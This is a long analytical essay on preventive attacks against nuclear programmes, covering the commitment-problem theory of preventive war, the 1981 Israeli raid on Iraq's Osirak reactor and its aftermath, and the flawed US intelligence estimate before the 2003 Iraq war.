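# Preventive attacks on latent weapons capability, from Osirak to Iran, and whether AI warnings could justify the same

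## What a preventive attack is, and why states attack capability

A preventive attack is the use of force to stop a danger that may arise later, before any enemy attack is imminent. Since 1981, several such attacks have targeted real or suspected nuclear weapons programmes. Israel bombed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 and a reactor at Al Kibar in Syria in 2007. The United States and its allies invaded Iraq in 2003. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and a larger war with Iran began in February 2026. Some strategists have proposed that states threaten rival artificial intelligence projects on similar grounds.

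None of the target states had a nuclear weapon when it was attacked. All the cases therefore raise the same question of why the attackers accepted harms that were certain (diplomatic anger, the risk of retaliation, and the deaths of pilots and civilians) to prevent a weapon that did not yet exist and might never have existed.

### Preventive and preemptive attacks

Two of Israel's wars with Egypt show the difference between prevention and preemption. In June 1967 Egyptian forces were massing in the Sinai desert, and Israel struck first. This was a preemptive attack, which Finkel (2024), in *Preventive War*, describes as a blow meant to disrupt an enemy's preparations for an offensive before they are complete. In 1956 no Egyptian offensive was close, but Egypt had bought arms from Czechoslovakia the year before, and Israel went to war partly to stop a threat that it expected to grow. Finkel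 treats 1956 as the main Israeli example of preventive war, and uses "preventive strike" only for a small operation, well below the threshold of war, that delays an enemy's build-up. The term "preventive attack" covers both preventive wars and preventive strikes.

Preemption and prevention differ in motive as well as timing. The political scientist Levy writes in *Preventive War* that leaders who preempt do not want a war but think one is coming anyway, and want the advantage of striking first. Leaders who choose prevention expect their state to lose ground to a rival, and would rather fight now than later on worse terms.

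*Striking First*, a 2006 RAND study, offers a reply to the "better now than later" argument. A distant enemy attack is rarely inevitable, because much can happen to avert it, and if nothing does, the threatened state can usually still preempt when the attack is imminent. This reply is weaker for nuclear weapons, because waiting may permanently remove the option to preempt. *Striking First* argues that an attacker would normally need to be able to destroy all the weapons of a state that already has the bomb. An attacker doesn't face this problem with a reactor that has never produced a bomb. Levy calls the nuclear threshold the clearest example of a step in military power that can trigger preventive action.

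Politicians often don't distinguish preemption from prevention. The US National Security Strategy of 2002 used "preemption" for strikes on threats "before they are fully formed", which the older definitions call prevention. The label matters because international law is far more permissive of force against an imminent attack than against a more distant threat.

### Capability without a weapon

The attackers mostly bombed latent capability, or latency, meaning the materials, equipment and skills from which a state could build a weapon it does not have. *What Good Is a Nuclear Threshold Capability?*, a study of Iran's nuclear strategy from 2023 to 2025, treats latency as a spectrum. A country near the bottom might have a uranium mine and a research reactor that runs on low-enriched fuel, while one near the top might have large enrichment or reprocessing plants, experts in the relevant explosives,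 and missiles that could carry a warhead.

A state's place on this spectrum measures what it could do, not what its leaders want, and many countries have some latency without any sign that they plan a bomb. Hedging means keeping the option open on purpose; Wyn Bowen and Matthew Moran, whom the study quotes, call it "latency with intent". Two states could own identical plants while only one of them was hedging, and an inspector could not tell which by counting the machines.

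A threshold state is far enough up the spectrum that it could build a nuclear weapon soon after deciding to, though there is no agreed cut-off. Some of the confusion in public debate also comes from the term "breakout time", which is the time a state needs to produce enough weapons-grade material for one bomb. It leaves out weaponization, the work of turning that material into a device that explodes, so a breakout time of two weeks does not mean that a state could have a bomb in two weeks.

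Hedging appeals to governments that want some of the protection of a bomb without the penalties for building one, or that are divided over whether to build it. Researchers disagree about whether hedging protects them. Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach found that states with latent nuclear capability were less likely to become targets in disputes, while Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark argue that latency brings more pressure and coercion. Both could be right about states at different distances from a bomb. As a state gets closer, its threat to build one becomes more believable, but its rivals also grow more afraid that they are running out of time to stop it.

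### Two routes to bomb material

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, meaning material that can sustain a fast chain reaction, and for most states this is the hardest part to get. They can enrich uranium or make plutonium.

Natural uranium is only about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb. Almost all the rest is uranium-238, which is slightly heavier. A gas centrifuge is a tall, narrow cylinder that spins a uranium gas at very high speed, so that the heavier molecules drift towards the wall and the gas near the centre becomes slightly richer in uranium-235. Because each machine enriches the gas so little, engineers link hundreds or thousands of them in series. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%. Uranium enriched to 20% or more counts as highly enriched, and weapons-grade uranium is enriched to about 90%. The same type of centrifuge can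 produce all of these levels, so a plant built to make reactor fuel is also a latent weapons capability.

Plutonium hardly occurs in nature. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons. Operators must then remove the used fuel and chemically separate the plutonium in another plant, a step called reprocessing. A reactor by itself therefore does not give a state bomb material, and some reactors are much better suited to producing it than others.

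The two routes present an attacker with very different targets. A reactor is one large building that takes years to construct, cannot move, and needs a cooling system. Destroying it before it starts up cuts off the supply of plutonium and releases little radioactivity. Once it has been running, the same raid could scatter dangerous material over the surrounding country, so the attacker has a reason to strike early, when there is the least evidence of the owner's purpose.

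Centrifuges fit in modest-sized halls, which a state can spread around the country or dig into a mountain. A state that makes its own centrifuges can also replace them. Berenji (2025), in *Why Israel's security doctrine won't help it achieve strategic stability*, writes that much of Iran's programme was fortified, deep underground and dispersed, unlike the Iraqi and Syrian reactors, and that Iran had far more expertise than Iraq or Syria. Bombing a centrifuge hall leaves most of that expertise intact.

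### Why a state might prefer to fight now

War destroys things that both sides value, so two governments that can foresee roughly how a war would end could agree on a similar division beforehand and avoid the damage. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, showed that under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. One of his explanations for why states sometimes fail to reach it is the commitment problem. A rising state cannot make a believable promise not to use its future strength, so a rival may prefer to fight while it is still stronger. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, developed this argument, and the example below follows his set-up with invented numbers.

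Two states, West and East, share an oilfield that yields 100 a year. West now gets 65 and East gets 35. If they fight, the winner takes the whole field for good, but the war permanently cuts its yield to 80 a year. Today West would have a 70% chance of winning. East is about to acquire a weapon that will reduce that chance to 30%.

In a war today, West can expect 70% of 80, or 56 a year, and East can expect the other 24. Both get more than that under the present division.

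Now suppose West waits. An armed East could expect 70% of 80 from a war, or 56 a year, so it will accept no less than that in peace. That leaves West with at most 44 a year, and fighting then would leave it with an expected 24. West therefore attacks now, because it can expect 56 a year from a war now and at most 44 from a later peace.

While arming, East might try to buy West off by handing over the entire 100 for one year. Compared with going to war, West would gain 44 that year and lose 12 in every later year, so four years of losses would exceed the gain. West would take the offer only if it valued next year's income at less than about 79% of this year's.

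War does not always pay. It depends on how far the balance will shift and on how much the fighting destroys:

| | War destroys | East's chance of winning, before and after arming | West's yearly return from war now | Most West can keep in peace later | West's better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original case | 20% | 30%, then 70% | 56 | 44 | Fight |
| Smaller shift in power | 20% | 30%, then 50% | 56 | 60 | Wait |
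| Costlier war | 40% | 30%, then 70% | 42 | 58 | Wait |

In Powell's notation, *d* is the fraction of the good that war destroys and Δ is the rise in East's chance of winning. A sufficiently patient West fights if Δ(1 − *d*) > *d*. In the original case, Δ is 0.4 and *d* is 0.2, so West fights because 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, which is greater than 0.2.

The result depends on the kind of damage war does. In Powell's model, war permanently lowers the value of the prize. Fearon treats the cost of war as a one-time loss and lets the rising state set the terms once it is strong. In his version, the declining state attacks if δ*p*₂ − *p*₁ > *c*(1 − δ)², where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the rising state's chances of winning before and after the shift, *c* is the declining state's cost of war, and δ is the weight it puts on the next period relative to this one. As δ approaches 1, the cost term shrinks to zero, so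 a very patient state would fight over almost any lasting decline.

East could avert the war by promising West 60 a year for ever, if West could believe it. Both governments want this deal, because West would get more than the 56 it expects from fighting, and East would keep 40 rather than the 24 it expects from a war today. But once East is armed it can get 56 by force, so keeping its promise would leave it 16 a year worse off, and no court or police force exists to hold it to the bargain. Both sides know this in advance. As Political Violence at Glance's *Commitment Problems and Preventive War* explains, the guarantee that both would like becomes worthless once the rising state is dominant.

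A promise to limit the strength itself is more likely to work. If East accepted restrictions that kept its chance of winning at 50%, West would have no reason to attack, and Fearon notes that a rising state can have an incentive to restrain its own growth to avoid an attack. But West must be able to check that East is complying. In the model in *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2014), peace holds when the rival can see every military investment, because the threat of attack deters the build-up. A state that can arm in secret may be tempted to finish the weapon before its rival can respond, and a rival that knows this may attack without conclusive evidence. This is the strategic case for safeguards, the inspections and accounting that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check that nuclear material is not going to weapons.

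This argument captures the pressure to act before a threshold in the attacks since 1981, but it leaves out at least three things. The first is the fear of being attacked. In the model, West attacks because it dislikes the peace it would have to accept later, and nobody expects East to invade. Israeli leaders, however, have talked about survival. Menachem Begin, the prime minister who ordered the Osirak raid, said afterwards that "another Holocaust would have happened", and the Begin doctrine that grew out of the raid holds that Israel will not let states that seek its elimination develop weapons of mass destruction. One can add that fear to the example by giving East some chance of using its weapon. This makes waiting look worse, but the case for attacking then depends on a judgement of East's intentions that the simple version did not need.

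In the example, war removes the loser from the bargaining, whereas a state that has lost a reactor remains in it. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) object that the standard commitment accounts explain why fighting starts but do not adequately explain how it can end. This is the central difficulty for a limited strike. With the numbers above, each year of delay is worth 21 to West (its present 65 minus the later 44), and the problem returns when East has rebuilt. Levy likewise argues that if the target can recover within a few years, the benefit may be too short-lived to justify the risk.

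Many power shifts have also passed without a war over them. Britain let the United States overtake it at the end of the nineteenth century, and the United States did not attack the Soviet or Chinese nuclear programmes during the Cold War. Levy can think of no war for which the preventive motive was sufficient on its own. A rival's growing capability gives a government a reason to consider attacking, but whether it attacks also depends heavily on old quarrels, what it expects the rival to want, and what it would likely lose by attacking.

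### Two ways of being wrong

West knew that East was going to arm, but real governments have to judge whether a state will, and they can be wrong in two ways. A false positive is the judgement that a state will build a dangerous weapon when, left alone, it would not. A false negative is the opposite mistake.

A preventive attack depends on a prediction about what another state would do if left alone, and the attack removes the evidence that would test it. If a government holds back, it will eventually learn whether it judged well, because the other state either builds the weapon or doesn't. Suppose it instead bombs a reactor, and no weapon appears in the next twenty years. The raid may have prevented one, or the other state may never have been going to build one, in which case the attackers killed people for nothing. Both explanations fit the outcome, and the attacking government will naturally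 credit the raid.

If the target state launches a secret weapons programme after the attack, defenders of the raid can cite this as proof that its leaders wanted a bomb all along, and critics can reply that the raid persuaded them to want one. Documents and defectors' testimony sometimes help settle which side is right. An occupying army can search the country, as the Americans did in Iraq after the 2003 invasion, and establish what weapons existed when it invaded, but it cannot establish in the same way what the government would have built ten years later.

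## Osirak, 1981: the first raid to destroy a reactor and what Iraq did next

On 7 June 1981, Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built research reactor outside Baghdad. The argument over whether such raids prevent weapons or provoke them goes back to this attack. Many American and Israeli officials came to call it a success. After the United States overthrew Saddam Hussein in 2003, researchers could interview his nuclear scientists and read captured documents. Much of what they found is evidence against calling the raid a success, though it isn't conclusive.

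### What France sold to Iraq

Iraq had signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), under which most states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and accept IAEA inspections. In late 1974 it began talks with France about buying a gas-graphite reactor, a type that makes plutonium efficiently. According to Reiter's *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, this reactor would have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France refused and instead sold Iraq an Osiris-class research reactor and a smaller one for training.

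Osirak was a swimming-pool reactor, meaning its core sat in a tank of ordinary water. Engineers use such reactors to test how materials stand up to heavy neutron bombardment. Osirak's nominal power was 70 megawatts, but Reiter notes that, as built, it could run at only 40.

Iraq could in principle have used the reactor's fuel directly in a bomb. France had agreed to supply weapons-grade uranium, enriched to 93%, and delivered about 12 kg in 1980. Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*, an account of the Israeli intelligence effort, puts the reactor's load at about 13 kg, which it describes as close to the amount needed for a weapon. France had also offered Caramel, a substitute fuel enriched to only about 7% and useless for a bomb, but Iraq rejected it, and the fuel was not yet commercially available.

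French officials also told Washington about secret technical measures to make misuse harder, such as irradiating the fuel before delivery, which makes it dangerous to handle. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021) reprints an introduction to the declassified US papers by the National Security Archive, a research group in Washington. The Archive judged that irradiation would have been effective, but could not establish whether France had told Israel about it.

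The other possibility was to make plutonium. Operators would have irradiated extra uranium in or around the core, then separated the plutonium in shielded laboratories supplied by Italy. Reiter collected several estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The last column below divides 5 kg, the amount he says the most sophisticated bomb design requires, by each estimate. Iraq might not have mastered such a design, so it would probably have needed more.

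| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | about 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraqi programme, late 1979 | about 2 kg | 2½ years |
| France | about 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | about 8 kg | 7 to 8 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of these, estimating that Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough material for one warhead. Much of the difference between the estimates probably reflects different assumptions about how boldly Iraq would cheat. The CIA thought that a blanket of uranium around the core could raise output to 10 kg a year, but that Iraq would struggle to build one without the IAEA or the French noticing.

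Iraq had accepted close supervision. IAEA inspectors were to visit every two to four weeks, cameras were to monitor the core, and French staff were to work at the reactor through 1989. Reiter writes that making enough plutonium for one bomb would have required moving highly radioactive rods in and out of the pool some 1,200 times, rearranging the core to avoid suspicion, and falsifying the operating records. It would also have used more fuel than research required, and France had promised to withhold new fuel if it found evidence of misuse.

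Roger Richter, a former IAEA official, argued after the raid that these checks would have failed, though critics pointed out that he had never been assigned to Iraq. Iraq had shut inspectors out for a few months in 1980, saying that Iranian bombing had made the site unsafe, and its wartime blackouts in January 1981 could have blinded the cameras. Reiter replies that some French technicians stayed on site while the inspectors were shut out and had access to the fuel, and that the IAEA later accounted for all of it.

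The safeguards therefore offered strong protection against slow, secret plutonium production, but less against a government that decided to break with the inspectors and keep the highly enriched fuel. Bennett Ramberg, a former US State Department official, writes in the Arms Control Association's *Osirak and Its Lessons for Iran Policy* that Iraq tried to turn the French fuel into a weapon shortly before the 1991 Gulf War but failed.

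### Begin's case and the Israeli doubters

Israel had reasons to distrust French assurances. In September 1975 Saddam, then vice-president, publicly described the purchase as "the first actual step in the production of an Arab atomic weapon". Iraq had sent hundreds of tanks to fight Israel in 1973 and regularly called for its elimination. Israel had also hidden its own weapons work behind a reactor at Dimona, so its leaders knew how it could be done. Documents described in the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor* show that US diplomats were suspicious too, telling Italy in July 1979 that they strongly believed Iraq was pursuing a nuclear capability.

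Before the strike, Israeli diplomats pressed France to cancel the sale. In April 1979 Israeli agents set off explosions in a warehouse at La Seyne-sur-Mer, on the French coast, where the reactor core was awaiting shipment. Reiter thinks Israeli agents may also have murdered an Egyptian nuclear engineer and two Iraqi engineers who worked for the programme. France repaired the core and the project went on.

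On 30 September 1980, eight days into its war with Iraq, Iran sent two F-4 Phantoms to bomb the nuclear complex. The CIA reported the next day that "only secondary buildings were hit", according to Unredacted's *Document Friday When Iran Bombed Iraq's Nuclear Reactor* (2012), but the raid prompted hundreds of French staff to leave. A magazine article that gave no sources started the popular story that Iran later photographed the damaged site and secretly passed the pictures to Israel.

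Two weeks after the Iranian raid, Prime Minister Menachem Begin asked his security cabinet to approve an Israeli one. Ezer Weizman had suspended the plan as defence minister, but he resigned in May 1980, and Begin took over the ministry and revived the plan. Deputy Prime Minister Yigael Yadin and the head of military intelligence, General Yehoshua Saguy, were among those who questioned Iraq's ability to build a bomb and warned of the political damage. Saguy thought Iraq would need five to ten years to produce the material for a weapon. Begin assumed a worst case of one or two years, and the cabinet backed him by ten to six.

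If Saguy's estimate was right, Israel could have waited several years to see whether France changed the fuel or the war with Iran ruined the programme. Begin answered that Israel could not safely wait for the reactor to start, because bombing it afterwards could spread lethal contamination as far as Baghdad. A Congressional Research Service analyst later judged lethal exposure in Baghdad very unlikely, though people at the site might have received some radiation.

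The reactor's start-up date was disputed. Israel's foreign intelligence service, the Mossad, expected it to be running by June 1981, but French technicians later said they had been aiming for the end of the year. Mordechai Gur, a former chief of staff in the opposition Labor Party, said after the raid that the reactor was less advanced than Begin had suggested, according to JTA's *Israel Raid Becomes Tangled in Election Campaign Politics*. He thought Begin could have waited until after the 30 June election, which Begin's party narrowly won.

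### The raid and the doctrine

Eight F-16s, escorted by F-15s, flew more than 1,000 km to the reactor. Each F-16 carried two 2,000-pound bombs, and eight of the sixteen hit the target, according to The National Interest's *In 1981, Israel's Deadly Air Force Took out Saddam Hussein's Only Nuclear*. The attack lasted less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. All the Israeli aircraft returned.

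*Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981* (Kroeger, 1981), a UPI story, reports that the attack came on a Sunday, when most of the foreign technicians had the day off. But an Israeli intelligence officer had studied the times of phone calls from the site and found it nearly empty on Fridays and Saturdays, with some work on Sundays. He told his superiors and never learned whether anyone had used the information.

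Israeli military intelligence wanted to blame the raid on Iran, but Begin refused and announced it the next day. His government's 9 June statement, reproduced in the Jewish Virtual Library's *Menachem Begin Administration* (1981), claimed that France had sold Iraq a disguised bomb factory and that Saddam had named Israel as the target. It cited sources it called unquestionably reliable for both claims. Time's *Attack* reported that Begin told reporters the reactor would soon have let Iraq make three to five Hiroshima-size bombs.

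Parts of this case lost support within days. JTA's *Raid on Reactor Heats Up Israel's Election Politics* reported that Israeli military experts knew nothing of the secret underground bomb plant Begin had described. The Foreign Ministry had told its missions to stop using a supposed quotation from Saddam about bombing Israel because officials could find no direct source for it.

The claim about three to five bombs depends on the estimate of the reactor's output. At 5 kg each, three bombs would take 15 kg of plutonium. The reactor would produce that in just under two years at Israel's estimate of 8 kg a year, or in fifteen years at the CIA's estimate of 1 kg a year. Israel's estimate holds only if Iraq could have run the reactor for plutonium without interference.

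Begin also turned the raid into a policy, the Begin doctrine. "This attack will be a precedent for every future government in Israel," he told the American programme *Face the Nation*, according to All Israel News. He did not say how close to a weapon a state had to be, or how good the evidence had to be, for the precedent to apply. His warning gave other governments a reason to hide what they were building, and Reiter notes that Iraq, Iran and North Korea all dispersed and concealed nuclear facilities after 1981.

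The immediate penalties for Israel were light. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the raid in Resolution 487. The United States also held back deliveries of F-16s to Israel, but resumed them within a few months. President Reagan's officials gradually learned that Begin had clearly indicated to the Carter administration that a strike might come, and that the warnings had not reached them.

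### From a drifting programme to a secret one

The Norwegian political scientist Braut-Hegghammer (2011) argues in *Revisiting Osirak* that Iraq was not making a determined effort to build a bomb before Israel's strike in June 1981. She interviewed Jafar Dhia Jafar, the physicist who later ran the weapons programme, and other Iraqi scientists. She describes a programme that lacked consistent political direction, basic organisation and any large facility outside the inspectors' reach. Political support for a weapons option was "inconsistent at best", a phrase quoted in The National Interest's *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*.

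Jafar was in detention. The regime had arrested another leading scientist, Hussain al-Shahristani, in 1979, and detained Jafar after he complained about it. A government rushing to build a bomb would probably not have locked up two of its most senior nuclear scientists.

Even so, Iraq was building latent capability at Osirak, with at least some intent behind it. In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 policy brief for the Belfer Center, Braut-Hegghammer says that Iraq wanted the reactor as a source of know-how. The experience would have been useful if Iraq later acquired a better plutonium reactor that nobody was inspecting.

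Reiter, writing six years before her, dates the intent earlier, reporting that in December 1979 Saddam ordered his scientists to defy the NPT and build a weapon. His source is a memoir by Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal called Hamza a professional liar, and the former weapons inspector David Albright, who had once written with Hamza, concluded that Hamza had begun to exaggerate his experiences. Other evidence does show that Saddam wanted a bomb. Ramberg cites records of private meetings between 1978 and 1981 at which Saddam repeatedly told aides that Iraq needed nuclear weapons to confront Israel. But his government had not yet organised itself to build one.

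That changed in September 1981, within months of the raid, when Saddam brought Jafar back to work on the programme, which Jafar eventually ran. According to Reiter, Saddam told him that Iraq needed a deterrent against Israeli aggression and that the goal was now to build a weapon in secret. Imad Khadduri, another of the scientists, said in the Institute for Public Accuracy's release *Israeli Attack on Iraqi Nuclear Facility *Began* Weapons Program* that he had been certain the earlier work was peaceful, and that anger at the bombing made him and his colleagues willing to work on a military programme.

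Reiter reports that the programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion, but does not say what period each sum covers. Others give smaller figures: Patrick Sullivan of the Modern War Institute describes a tenfold increase in scientists and money, and the journalist Bob Woodward, quoted in +972 Magazine's *Don't believe Bibi*, gives a figure of 5,000 people. The exact size is uncertain, but all of these figures imply that the staff grew at least tenfold.

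Iraq also learned to hide the work. Jafar persuaded Saddam to stay in the NPT, because leaving would have looked like a confession. IAEA inspectors could keep confirming that Osirak was a ruin while Iraq built elsewhere. The KGB taught Iraqi engineers to disperse and disguise their plants, to block heat that reconnaissance might detect, and to fit walls that would blow out under bombing but leave the rest of the structure standing for quick repair.

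The new programme enriched uranium. One method was electromagnetic isotope separation, in which magnets bend a beam of uranium ions and the lighter uranium-235 follows a slightly tighter curve into a separate collector. Another was the gas centrifuge, for which Iraq obtained technology from West Germany. By August 1990 Iraq had one working centrifuge, the equipment to make more, and plans for a secret plant of 1,000. At that point, Jafar expected to have enough material for a first bomb by 1993 or 1994. Albright later estimated that Iraq would have had enough for two bombs by 1995 and could have produced enough for three a year by 1997.

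Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition went to war with Iraq in January 1991. The coalition bombed the nuclear sites it knew about, but it knew little about the enrichment programme and missed significant parts of it. UN and IAEA inspectors found the rest after the ceasefire and destroyed it. The extent of what they found surprised them, which made later analysts much more willing to believe that Saddam was hiding something.

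### The case for the raid

The raid did remove Iraq's most advanced route to plutonium, and France never rebuilt Osirak. In 1985 Iraq began work on a secret replacement, Project 182, but had abandoned it by 1988 without getting beyond theoretical studies. Braut-Hegghammer herself says the raid forced Iraq onto a more difficult and time-consuming technical path, which was enrichment.

Jeremy Tamsett, whose defence of the raid Reiter considers the best argued, builds on this point. He argues that Iraq struggled with enrichment throughout the 1980s because Israel had destroyed the alternative, and that it reached 1991 without a bomb. If it had already had one, the coalition might have hesitated to expel it from Kuwait. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, personally thanked the Israeli pilots for making the job easier. During the Kuwait crisis, Israeli specialists had told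 the Los Angeles Times that without the raid Iraq would by then have had enough plutonium for nuclear weapons (*'81 Israeli Raid on Iraq Reactor Called Crucial*).

A delay can be valuable even if the target resumes work the next day, because something else may happen in the meantime. Saddam did resume, but he then started a war that ended the programme. On this view, it doesn't matter much that the raid made him more determined, since he ran out of time.

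To estimate the delay, we can make assumptions that favour the raid, namely that Osirak would have started up at the beginning of 1982 and that Iraq would have made plutonium from the first day without ever being caught. After the raid, Jafar expected a first bomb's worth of uranium in 1993 or 1994. The table compares that date with the date when Iraq would have had enough plutonium for a bomb, using the estimates above.

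| Estimate of Osirak's output | Enough plutonium for one bomb | Effect of the raid |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | Late 1982 | Delay of about 11 years |
| CIA | Start of 1987 | Delay of 6 to 7 years |
| Congressional Research Service, shortest time | 1992 | Delay of 1 to 2 years |
| Congressional Research Service, longest time | 2012 | Material 18 to 19 years sooner |

So the raid looks very effective if Israel was right about the reactor and the inspectors would have failed. Reiter holds that the inspectors would have succeeded, in which case Iraq would have gotten no plutonium from Osirak and the raid had nothing there to delay. He adds that Iraq probably would not have had a working weapon by 1991 anyway, because its scientists had not solved design problems that a plutonium bomb would also have posed, including the explosive lenses that compress the core.

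Reiter's second point is weaker than his first. Iraq's design work was unfinished in 1991, perhaps partly because it had no bomb material. If Saddam had had several kilograms of plutonium in 1983 or 1984, he might have pushed the designers much harder. The French staff were due to stay only through 1989, so anyone who trusts the safeguards has to explain what would have restrained Iraq in 1990, when it was willing to seize inspected fuel for a bomb.

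But some defenders of the strike overstate its effect. Dany Shoham, a former Israeli military intelligence analyst, writes in the BESA Center's *Israel's Attacks on Nuclear Facilities in Iraq, Syria and Iran* (2025) that it set Iraq's bomb back by decades. Iraq expected to have enough uranium for its first bomb twelve or thirteen years after the raid, and the war over Kuwait stopped it.

### What nobody can rerun

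There is fairly good evidence that Osirak was a poor source of plutonium and was closely supervised, and that the Israeli government greatly overstated how soon the reactor could have produced several bombs. There is also good evidence that a much larger, hidden weapons programme followed the raid. But any judgement of the raid depends on what Saddam would have done if Israel had not destroyed Osirak, which is much harder to establish.

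Without the raid, Saddam Hussein might have let the programme continue without clear direction, in which case the raid created the danger it was meant to prevent. Or he might have started a secret enrichment programme a few years later, once it became clear that Osirak could not give him a bomb. Reiter concedes that successful inspections might have led him to do this, but argues that the raid did so anyway and probably sooner. Iraq also had reasons unrelated to the raid for wanting a bomb, since it was fighting a long war with Iran and believed that Israel already had nuclear weapons.

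The timing favours the critics. Jafar was back at work three months after the raid, and Saddam reportedly gave the raid as his reason. The US weapons inspectors' Duelfer Report (2004), quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited* (2005), reached a similar but narrower conclusion. It found that losing the reactor and failing to replace it compelled Iraq to pursue a more clandestine enrichment programme by the mid-1980s. That explains why Iraq turned to secret enrichment, but it doesn't show that Iraq would have had no weapons programme without the raid.

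Much of the rest comes from people with a stake in the story. A scientist who worked on a bomb for a dictator has an obvious interest in saying he did only peaceful research until a foreign attack, and Khadduri's account is of this kind. Hamza, as a defector, had the opposite incentive. Braut-Hegghammer's account is stronger than either because events such as the arrests show the disorder she describes, so it doesn't depend only on what the scientists later said about their motives.

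Nobody can strictly say whether Osirak was a false positive. Israel was mostly right that Saddam wanted nuclear weapons, but mostly wrong about how much the reactor could help him get them.

The raid looks better after the Gulf War than it would have a few months before the war. On 1 August 1990, the day before Iraqi troops entered Kuwait, Iraq had a hidden programme and expected to have enough uranium for its first bomb in three or four years. Its enemies did not know where all the plants were. Begin had promised that Israel would strike again if necessary, but Israel would first have had to find those plants. The coalition failed to find them all in 1991, even with a far larger air force and weeks of bombing.

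## Iraq, 2003: a war over weapons that did not exist

On 20 March 2003 the United States and its allies invaded Iraq. Their main argument was that Saddam Hussein had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding the nuclear programme that inspectors had dismantled after the Gulf War. The occupying forces searched the country for more than a year. The only chemical weapons they recovered dated from before 1991, and they found no nuclear programme. The search and later inquiries produced much better evidence about how this warning went wrong than exists about Osirak.

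### The surprise of 1991

The overestimate of Iraq's weapons programmes in 2002 grew out of an underestimate twelve years earlier. In November 1990 American analysts had not detected an organised nuclear weapons programme, and they judged that Iraq probably would not have a bomb until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War, inspectors found an enrichment programme that showed Iraq had been much closer. The *Case Study* on Iraq in the 2005 report of the WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, calls the discovery humbling.

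The agencies had underestimated Iraq's biological weapons too. Before the Gulf War they thought Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agents. In 1995, after Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamal defected, Iraq began to admit how much it had made, which came to 30,165 litres.

After these surprises, the agencies expected Saddam to restart his programmes when UN inspectors left in 1998, though by December 2000 they still saw no sign of major steps towards a bomb. By then, a lack of evidence no longer reassured them. In one memorandum, the CIA told a senior official that years of fruitless searches for mobile biological laboratories "indicate they are well hidden". The WMD Commission found no sign that the analysts had considered that the laboratories might not exist.

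### An estimate in nineteen days

The main statement of the American case was a National Intelligence Estimate, in which the US intelligence agencies set out their joint view. Several senators asked for one in September 2002, as Congress prepared to vote on the use of force. According to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004), officials had begun work by 12 September and printed the estimate on 1 October. Such estimates typically take three to six months. To save time, the drafters borrowed language from earlier papers and skipped the review by outside experts. A senior official later said that these experts would simply have agreed with the estimate.

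In *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2002), the agencies expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, and moderate confidence that it did not yet have a nuclear weapon but was likely to have one by 2007 to 2009. But they said they lacked specific information on many key aspects of the programmes.

The CIA published an unclassified version, *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002), the same month. The secret text began "We judge that Iraq has continued" its weapons programmes. The CIA cut "We judge that" from the public version, so the public read a judgement as a fact.

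### The aluminium tubes

Most of the nuclear case depended on metal tubes. In March 2001, US intelligence agencies learned that Iraq was trying to buy very large numbers of high-strength aluminium tubes abroad. The CIA thought they were rotors, the spinning cylinders inside gas centrifuges. The Department of Energy, which employs the US government's main nuclear experts, thought Iraq wanted them for 81-millimetre artillery rockets, and the State Department's intelligence bureau agreed.

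The tubes had the same dimensions and alloy as those Iraq had used in its Nasser 81 rocket and declared to the IAEA in 1996. But the US Army's conventional weapons experts did not know the rocket's dimensions. They advised that the tubes would make poor rocket bodies, which made the CIA more confident that they were for centrifuges. A CIA officer proposed getting the specifications of the Italian rocket that Iraq had copied, but the agency refused in early September 2002 because it had already judged the tubes to be for centrifuges.

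Engineers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory found that centrifuges with rotors of the aluminium tubes' diameter could enrich uranium, but not well. Iraq would have needed 10,000 to 14,000 such centrifuges to make one bomb a year. A prototype it had built before 1991 had four to five times the capacity of one of these machines. The CIA replied that Iraq would build what it could, and that old designs with aluminium rotors were the only ones it had built without much foreign help.

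Every agency agreed that the tubes *could* be used in centrifuges. The CIA reported both this agreement and the dispute to policymakers. Many analysts came to treat the tubes as proof of a revived programme, inferring an intention from rather weak evidence of a capability.

By then analysts could read almost any fact as support for the theory. When Iraq said the tubes were for rockets, they called this a cover story. The estimate also cited the "high" price of up to $17.50 a tube as a sign of how badly Iraq wanted them, although an American manufacturer quoted the Energy Department $19.27 for a less precise version.

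After the invasion, the Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that searched for weapons, concluded that rockets were the best explanation for the aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy. It still seemed odd that, shortly before the war, Iraq had accepted cruder, locally made tubes for its rockets while trying to buy precise ones abroad. The investigators attributed this to bureaucratic confusion and engineers' fear of their bosses. They also found that Iraq already owned 500 tons of wider aluminium shafts, whose diameter was better suited to centrifuges, and was using them in its rocket work.

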